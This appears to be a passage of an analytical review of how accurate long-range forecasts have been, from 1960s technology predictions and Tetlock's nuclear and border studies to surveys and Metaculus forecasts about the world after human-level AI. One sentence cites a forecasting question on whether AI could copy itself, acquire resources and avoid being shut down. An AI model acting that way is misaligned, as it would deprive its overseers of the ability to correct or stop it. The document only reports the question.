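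Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. They were right if wide access means thousands of users, but decades too early if it means billions. Even a numerical forecast can be ambiguous. In 1977 someone predicted that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. That was right for new cars sold that year, which averaged about 28.5, but too high for all cars on the road, which averaged about 22.

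Few forecasters said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Getting half of their predictions right would be a good result if they gave each a 50% chance, but a very bad one if they gave each 90%.

Most studies also lack a baseline, meaning a simple rule to compare the forecasts with. For example, a forecast made in 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. The forecast was off by about 10, but it was much more accurate than a straight line through the measurements from 1959 to 1972, which would have given about 352.

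Muehlhauser also found that forecasters had little reason to try hard, because hardly anyone planned to check the results. And because nobody had randomly assigned methods to forecasters, it was difficult to tell which methods had helped.

Muehlhauser then commissioned a new study from the team that had done one of the better earlier ones. They registered their plan in advance and collected forecasts from documents going back to the 1960s. The study, which Mullins published in 2018, had many of the same problems. One forecast was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources for the actual number disagreed, and one counted only from age 15. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the random guesses the study used as a baseline.

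We can learn little from a single accuracy percentage, high or low, until we know what the forecasters claimed and how someone scored their claims. None of this is evidence that long-range forecasts fail.

### Technology forecasts

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurology. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. About 45 of the 100 met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

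Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepted Albright's grading of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and asked how confident the two had been. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 less likely innovations and called them even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have considered the 100 likelier innovations more than 83% likely.

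If we read Kahn and Wiener's confidence as 90%, their Brier score is about 0.45, where lower is better. Someone who knew nothing and gave every innovation a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener knew a great deal about technology, but did worse because they were overconfident.

They were more cautious about the future as a whole. They warned that their "surprise-free" projection might be the most likely of a thousand possible futures and still have less than a 1% chance of coming true. They also thought broad, slow trends were much easier to project than sequences of unique events.

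Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. He suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar difference. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements for accuracy, allowing partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

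Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a much less favorable one from 2013, when Fye and colleagues found that 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years but only 14% at longer ones. In the smallest of the long-range studies, Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 predictions that experts made in 1981 about mental health care in 2011.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
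|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967 for 2000 | Experts' average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events at least 11 years ahead | The event came close to the forecast year | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 predictions, 1981 for 2011 | The event happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements, 1990s for 2020 | The technology existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

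Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring rules. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast a new kind of drone for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the horizon, or 7.5 years, so they would have marked the forecast wrong because the drone came 15 years early. Kott and Perconti would have marked it entirely right. They required only that a prototype had passed its tests, someone was selling the technology, or an army was trying it out. That is a sensible standard for deciding what research to pay for, but meeting it doesn't show that a forecaster can say when something will happen or how much people will use it.

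Kott and Perconti made other choices that affected the score. They left out vague statements, removed the forecasters' caveats, and kept statements that contradicted each other. One source said lasers would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft laser that could shoot down planes. Statements about electromagnetic guns conflicted in a similar way. These two pairs make up four of the nine statements about weapons that fire at visible targets, and at most one statement in each pair could be right. That category's low score of 0.50 therefore partly reflects disagreement among forecasters.

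The 72% in the mental health study is also weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks, because someone who tossed a coin for each of the 18 predictions would do at least that well about one time in 20.

Kott and Perconti point out that none of these scores counts the new technologies that nobody had forecast. A forecaster could be right about every item on a list and still miss the most important invention.

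### The dispute over futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best, getting roughly half of his scoreable predictions right. Karnofsky was responding to people who think such forecasts are bad enough to ignore, and he concluded that the track record of futurists seemed fine.

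The programmer Dan Luu disagreed after scoring predictions by a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He marked 10% of Patrick Dixon's predictions as accurate, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's. Many other predictions, including most of Alvin Toffler's, were too vague to score.

Assessments of the same forecaster can differ widely. In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions and counted 86% as correct. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess predictions from one of his books, and found the results surprisingly good but far worse than his own assessment.

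How strictly predictions are graded can, by itself, greatly change a forecaster's measured accuracy. Suppose 20 of a futurist's 100 predictions came true, 15 nearly did, 40 failed and 25 were too vague to judge. The futurist's accuracy would be 20% if only the predictions that came true counted as correct, but about 47% if near misses also counted and the vague predictions were excluded.

| Scoring rule | Share correct |
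|---|---|
| Count only full successes, out of all 100 | 20% |
| Leave out the vague predictions | 27% |
| Also give half marks for near misses | 37% |
| Count near misses as successes | 47% |

The choice of forecasters also affects how accurate forecasts appear. People still read Asimov and Clarke partly because some of their predictions came true, so a sample of famous writers probably makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. Luu didn't choose people by their success, but the list may have favoured those who made bold claims and attracted attention.

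Neither set of percentages reflects how hard the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions and makes very conservative ones himself. A futurist who is right 30% of the time might have shown more insight than Caplan if informed people had given each of the futurist's predictions only a 5% chance. Without such a baseline, the same record can fairly be described as either "fine" or "poor".

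Luu also tried to explain why some predictors did better than others. The worst applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew only superficially, and rarely examined their mistakes. The better ones, such as Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft, knew their field in depth. This is plausible, but Luu chose the successful predictors from memory, so the comparison could reflect which successes came to mind. Luu concluded that recent work on the far future, including forecasts about AI, uses methods like those that failed. One reader replied that other people's bad forecasts are weak evidence about a careful one that we can examine ourselves. That is reasonable if we can tell good arguments from bad ones in the field, but the failed futurists' readers presumably thought they could too.

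### Bombs and borders over 25 years

One study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), did compare recorded probabilities with baselines. It used forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked both groups how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The second group also judged whether borders would change or regions would secede.

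Borders and nuclear arsenals were chosen as subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Both change slowly, but often enough that a forecast of no change is sometimes wrong. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

The table shows average Brier scores. The "no change" rule gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every event a probability equal to how often such events actually happened over that period. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the base-rate rule is hard to beat.

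| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation beat both baselines and the non-experts on forecasts of ten and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts on borders and secession did no better than non-experts, although both groups beat the baselines.

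Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation experts may have needed to ask only whether a country had a weapons programme, whether it feared for its survival, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, strikes or aid could persuade it to stop. In 1997 one forecaster singled out South Asia and North Korea on such grounds, and expected North Korea to take five to ten years. It tested a bomb nine years later. The conditions for changing a border are less well understood, and none is as definite as enriching uranium.

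The evidence is thin. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers, and the last two count twice because both groups judged them. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could not choose a probability between 0% and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked easy questions about a calm period. The experts may therefore have been lucky, although they kept their lead when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb.

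### What happens to accuracy as the horizon grows

For border questions, the forecasters' error rose from 0.06 at five years to 0.15 at 25. Much of this increase arose because more borders change over a longer period, so there is more to get wrong. The base-rate rule used the correct frequency at every horizon, and its error still rose from 0.09 to 0.17. The forecasters' lead over the rule shrank only from 0.03 to 0.02.

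On the nuclear questions, the experts did no better than the base-rate rule at five years, when almost nothing had happened yet, but led it by 0.05 at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them to longer periods. On these curves, forecasters looking just over 50 years ahead on border questions would do no better than giving everything a 50% chance, while the proliferation experts would still do better than that at 100 years. However, each curve was fitted to three points, and giving everything a 50% chance is a very easy rule to beat when most borders stay where they are.

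In shorter forecasts, the wording of a question can create an apparent horizon. Suppose a region has a 0.2% chance of a large earthquake each day, and we ask whether one will hit within a year. At the start, the chance of no earthquake is 48%. If none has come with ten days left, it is 98%. The forecast has become much more accurate because less time remains, even though no one has learned more about earthquakes. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project included questions of this kind. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters in the project did no better than chance. The best ones, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did clearly better, and were about as accurate then as they were four months before closing.

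People also misjudge how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most of Tetlock's forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more gave later estimates that were too low by this formula. The proliferation experts came closest to it. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, probably because so much of their disagreement was random error.

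Good scores over a quiet period can also hide a weakness. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. Since no war came, the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes. If a disaster happens, the Brier score is hardly different for someone who gave it a 1% chance (0.98) and someone who gave it 0.1% (almost 1.00), while the logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9.

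### Why AI is a hard subject for experts

Armstrong and colleagues compared AI prediction with the tasks on which psychologists have found experts reliable. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they soon learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts. They do badly when events are unique, conditions change and feedback is slow. AI prediction has nearly all the features that make experts unreliable. Feedback matters most, and people get almost none when they predict the effects of a machine that doesn't exist.

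Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made up to 2012. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years among experts and 27 among everyone else. Over a third of the predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and those that had already failed followed the same pattern. These predictions were about when AI would arrive, but the same people often forecast what it will do, with even less feedback.

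How credible a forecast seemed was also a poor guide to its accuracy. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field of AI, came from leading researchers who had divided the problem sensibly into parts. They expected significant progress on language, abstraction or self-improving machines in one summer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who compared AI research to alchemy, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues judge that a fair observer at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group more.

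They still recommend breaking predictions into parts so that other people can check each one. They distinguish progress that needs only hard work and money, which is fairly predictable, from progress that needs a new idea. The steady improvement of computer chips was the first kind. Their example of the second was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which was unsolved at the time. A forecast about the years after human-level AI is more trustworthy if it depends mainly on the first kind of progress, such as building more of a machine that already works.

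One suggested test for forecasts with no track record is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the forecaster's pattern would still hold. Robin Hanson's series of growth jumps does badly on this test, since farming or industry could easily have begun at other times. The trend in computer chips does better, because it is hard to think of small changes that would have broken it while modern industry continued. The test can reveal that a pattern depended on accidents, though it can't show that a pattern will last.

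### When five years hold fifty

People did the research throughout the period these studies cover, so forecasters could use calendar time as a rough measure of how much would change. That will stop being true if AI speeds up research. The table shows how many years of change at the old pace would happen in a given number of calendar years. In the last column, change runs at the old pace in the first year and twice as fast in each following year.

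| Calendar years | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 50 | 31 |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,023 |

Fye and colleagues found a 14% success rate for forecasts looking 11 years ahead. If change came ten times as fast as before, 11 years' worth would take about 13 months, and the 25 years' worth that Tetlock and colleagues studied would take two and a half years. If the pace instead kept doubling, the first two years would look almost normal, but a ten-year forecast would cover more change than any study has tested.

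This conversion assumes that everything speeds up together, which is unlikely. Software could change ten times as fast while elections, pregnancies and harvests kept their usual pace. A five-year forecast might then cover the equivalent of 50 years of change in software, 15 in factories and five in a country's constitution. For each subject, a forecaster has to decide whether change depends on research, on building things or on people making decisions.

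The same question affects estimates of risk. Suppose a dangerous accident has so far had a 1% chance of happening each year. If the danger depends on how much time passes, the chance over five years is about 5%. If it comes from new inventions, and these start to arrive ten times as fast, the chance over the same five years is about 39%. We can't tell from the past frequency alone which figure to use.

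Subjects that used to change slowly may also start to change quickly. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the underlying frequency of events changes suddenly, for instance when many new borders appear in a short time. They also think their best forecasters might be especially vulnerable, because those forecasters relied most on risk staying steady. Human-level AI could cause such a break or help governments keep conditions stable, and the scores from past forecasts can't show which.

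Like the nuclear forecasts of the 1940s, these scores come from a world where people made the decisions. The proliferation experts knew what governments fear and what persuades them to give up a weapon. That knowledge would help much less if AI systems were making the decisions.

Faster change would let forecasters learn sooner whether they were right. At ten times the old pace, a technology forecast that once took a decade to check could be checked in a year, so forecasters could get the feedback that Armstrong and colleagues found missing. They would have to use it quickly, because a government that used to revise its technology forecasts every five years would need to revise them every six months to keep the same amount of change between revisions.

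## What experts and forecasters expect after human-level AI

Nobody can yet check forecasts about the world after human-level AI, but researchers can collect them and see how much people agree. In an early attempt, Müller and Bostrom polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The typical respondent expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level machines, and saw about a one in three chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Later surveys have asked more people more detailed questions.

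### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four large surveys since 2016. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar than human-level AI, so the answers concern what would follow something closer to superintelligence. The table gives the median probabilities.

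| What happens after HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology advances dramatically faster worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans in all professions | 10% | 60% |

Respondents also judged how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. In this argument, progress might become more than ten times as fast in under five years if AI did nearly all research and development. The median respondent gave it about an even chance. The typical AI researcher therefore thinks an explosion is quite possible but doesn't expect one straight away.

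The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) shows that only about 300 people answered each question about explosive progress, far fewer than the size of the survey suggests. It also shows that the medians of 20% and 80% were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI went from winning at Go to writing essays and software over that period. The medians may have stayed the same because this progress had no bearing on what would follow HLMI, or because respondents were choosing round numbers for "unlikely" and "likely", which would not change much whatever happened.

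The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the 10% in the table makes no sense, because machines that did everything better than people would be vastly better from the first day. This is a good objection. AI abilities are so uneven that a machine better than people at every task would probably be vastly better at some, though it could in principle be only slightly better at all of them. Many respondents therefore seem not to have thought through what HLMI means.

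Researchers' expectations also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased systems, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join those companies.

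### One event with two dates

Two of the survey's dates offer a way to check how carefully respondents answered. The survey asked some respondents when machines could do every task, which gave a date of 2047 for HLMI, and others when machines could do every occupation, which gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

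Part of the gap may come from how the survey set up each question. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons and others, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That probably made them think of hard cases. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing seriously disrupted science. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

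The estimates also depended on the form of the answer. Respondents who named the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

These inconsistencies also make the forecasts about the aftermath harder to interpret. Someone who expects HLMI in 2047 but human surgeons until 2116 may be imagining a world where machines are better at everything and most people still have jobs. If so, that person's forecast for two years after HLMI is about a much less capable AI.

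One remedy is to treat the two questions as measuring the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines them and concludes that experts see a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103. This 55-year range describes the experts' beliefs more fairly than either median does.

### Good or bad for humanity

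In 2023 respondents also assigned probabilities to five long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability was 10% for extremely good outcomes, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 5% for extremely bad ones, such as human extinction. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and most of the pessimists gave extremely good ones at least 5%.

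The most recent survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median chance of extinction, or of people losing power just as severely and permanently, had risen from 5% to 10% in a year. The forecast date for machines that do every task had moved to 2042, and the date for every occupation to 2098, still 56 years later.

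Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. People who worry about AI might be more likely to reply, although in 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts looks for respondents. If the interviews by Field and colleagues are representative, the survey therefore misses many of the people who take explosive growth most seriously.

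Critics have also questioned the wording of the extinction questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that every respondent who finished the survey answered two of the four versions, and that all four gave similar results. This suggests that researchers really do give extinction a substantial chance, but not that they are right.

The researchers behind the average also disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of those in the 2024 survey put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that an outsider can't rely on experts who don't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% risk of extinction calls for much the same response as a 17% risk. Another suggested that some people who gave low estimates were already assuming that governments will restrict AI, in which case their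 estimates are no argument against restrictions. The survey didn't ask respondents what they assumed about government policy, so its results don't separate their views on the technology from their views on politics.

In 2024 respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should advance, with 34% favouring a faster pace and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys are separate, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from researchers changing their minds.

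### Forecasts for five years after AGI

Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus compete to give accurate probabilities. In July 2024 the site opened *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions about what the world might look like five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Forecasters can answer the same questions even if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. The series concentrates on futures in which AGI doesn't cause human extinction, so most of its forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving and humanity surviving it.

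The table shows forecasts from between October 2025 and July 2026. The user will_aldred wrote the first two questions, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) and *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024). The other two forecasts come from Longterm Wiki's copy of Metaculus's lists.

| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
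| Humans are extinct | 2% | 142 |
| Nuclear deterrence no longer holds | 30% | 34 |
| There is universal basic income | 35% | 94 |
| Human population | 8.79 billion | 41 |

In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was also that 39.7% of American adults would have jobs five years after AGI, with a range from 17.7% to 55.6%. The recent figure is about 60%, so the typical forecaster expects roughly a third of jobs to disappear. The population forecast, however, is close to what demographers already expected for the 2030s without AGI, so forecasters seem to expect AGI to change work far more than births and deaths.

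With only 34 forecasters, a few newcomers can noticeably change the result, and the figure for basic income moved by about ten points in a single week. Forecasters also get little reward for careful work, because nobody will know the answers until at least five years after AGI arrives. The questions are due to close on 1 January 2036, which leaves the full five years only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. Forecasters who expect AGI much later have to decide whether to answer for an early, sudden arrival or for the later one they expect.

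If humans die out, nobody will be left to award points on the extinction question, so a forecaster who cares only about points should answer 0% whatever the real risk is. The 2% forecast may therefore be too low, though many forecasters probably answer honestly anyway.

On a more popular Metaculus question, 357 forecasters estimated how long it will take to get from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence. Their median in July 2026 was 28 months, with a range from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. The AI researchers started from a higher level, machines that do every task better than people, so the remaining step should have been shorter. But their median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years. Differences in definition can't easily explain this gap, so the two groups probably disagree about how fast AI will improve.

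### How a forecasting tournament turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, argued with one another and revised their forecasts. According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

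Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked, and both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance by 2025, and AI experts about 9%. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%. But across all the tournament's short-term questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate.

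People who worry about AI often cite these results against the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction. The results weaken any argument that relies on slow AI progress. But the institute found that participants who were more accurate on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. People who are good at predicting what AI can do may also not be good at predicting its consequences, as Hinton's forecasts about radiology showed.

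A forecast of what follows AGI can also be right even if it expects AGI too late. Someone who expected AGI in 2070 could still be right about the five years after it arrives. The timing error matters if the forecaster assumed governments would use the extra decades to prepare.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but Todd found that their six-month forecasts tended to come true within six to 18 months. They have a good record on what AI can do, but most of their forecasts about its effects on society, such as the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, haven't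 come due.

### What the institute's panel expects

The institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Superforecasters used to expect slower progress than the experts did, but on this measure they now expect faster progress. This suggests that they can learn from their misses once a question has been scored, though they have had no such feedback on what happens after AGI.

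Most of the panel's questions look only a few years or decades ahead, and the answers already vary widely. For example, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected a tenth (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

The panel's best-known figure also shows how easily people can misread such surveys. The experts predicted what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid" AI scenario as the closest match for 2030, but Wladawsky-Berger reports the resulting 23% as the chance of that scenario. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, the average answer would be 23%, even though everyone was sure that most of the panel would choose something slower. The institute corrected its report after a critic pointed out the difference, according to *Introducing LEAP*,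 its announcement of the panel.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) asked economists and others to suppose that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3% to 4% a year in the late 2040s, far below the 30% a year that some growth models allow. Economists' median forecast for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 was about 55%, down from 62%. The economists disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable AI would become.

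The institute tested whether discussion could reduce disagreement in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important tasks by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by then was about 20%, while the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Neither estimate changed much after the discussions.

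The two groups agreed much more about the very long run. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave about a 40% chance of a very bad outcome involving AI, such as extinction or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave about 30%. Many of the sceptics were not confident that AI was safe, but they thought that societies change slowly and that people would have time to respond before a disaster.

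The institute also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. The best one was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups could expect the same events in the next few years and still disagree about the end of the century.

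### What interest rates suggest

Surveys cost respondents nothing if they are wrong, but investors can lose money. Economists have therefore looked for signs of transformative AI in real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save at all. In both cases borrowers must offer higher rates to persuade anyone to lend. A standard formula for this is

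r = ρ + m + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, m is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is growth in people's spending, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

The table shows the ten-year rate that people with different beliefs would require if ρ is 1% and γ is 1. In the two uncertain cases, growth is otherwise 2% a year.

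| Belief about the next ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth will be 2% a year | 3.0% |
| 20% chance that growth will be 30% a year | 5.1% |
| 20% chance of extinction | 5.3% |
| Growth will certainly be 30% a year | 31.3% |

A fairly small chance that people will either become 14 times richer or die raises the interest rate by about two percentage points. The two possibilities have almost equal effects because people that rich would hardly need a loan repaid, and people who had died wouldn't need it at all. So even if interest rates show that investors expect something extraordinary, we can't tell from the rates whether they expect it to be good or bad.

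Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that low real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years meant either that investors did not expect transformative AI in that period or that the market was mistaken. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they used data from many countries to show that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. This gives some support for the link between growth and interest rates at ordinary rates of growth, but nobody has data on growth of 30% a year.

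In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under standard theory, this means investors had either lowered their expectations of growth or come to see both extinction and extreme abundance as less likely.

Both results have other possible explanations. The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If workers expect AI to take their jobs while a few owners get rich, they may save more, which would push rates down even if investors expected explosive growth. Government borrowing and many other things also affect rates. Andrews and Farboodi could study only a limited number of releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks. A fall in yields after a release also reflects a change in investors'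 expectations, not their level. Yields could have fallen after the release of a very good model because investors had expected an even better one.

Investors who expect explosive growth may also find it hard to profit from that belief. They can borrow now and spend the money, but a bet that interest rates will rise may take years to pay off, and no one could collect on a bet on extinction. So low rates are reasonable evidence that most investors weren't planning for explosive growth or extinction, but much weaker evidence that neither will happen, since investors have no more experience of life after human-level AI than anyone else.

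### Whether more evidence would bring agreement

Some of the disagreement comes from ignorance that better questions and measurements could reduce. For example, surveys could already ask respondents whether they think machines that can do every task can also do every job. Other important data exist, but most people can't see them. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that publishing it would help competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a group that writes AI scenarios, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, while a sceptic complained that METR's report left out too much.

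Other disagreements have persisted despite a great deal of evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. Grace and colleagues found that researchers' expected dates moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 but did not converge. The sceptics and worriers in the institute's study agreed about how capable AI would become, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of 200.

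The world after human-level AI may be predictable even though experts disagree about it. In 1945, well-informed Americans disagreed widely about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, although there were good reasons to believe the short estimates. Disagreement can persist because some people reason badly, because people have different incentives, or because nobody has yet found the right thing to measure. Even if everyone agreed, they might all be making the same mistake, as most classical economists did about growth.

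The disagreement among experts limits how much anyone can rely on a particular forecast. If one group gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 25%, at least one group is badly calibrated, and neither has a record that would show which. More data about AI's effect on research could settle how fast AI is improving. But the sceptics and worriers would still need evidence about how quickly governments and companies respond to powerful AI, and much of that evidence will come only as those responses happen.

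## Scenarios of the years after, and how they have been graded

Writing a scenario means saying who does what, in which order, and how governments and companies respond, whereas someone answering a survey can give AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without saying how it would happen. Scenario writers usually write a history of the next year, assume that all of it has happened, write the following year on that basis, and continue until the story reaches an ending.

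### The price of detail

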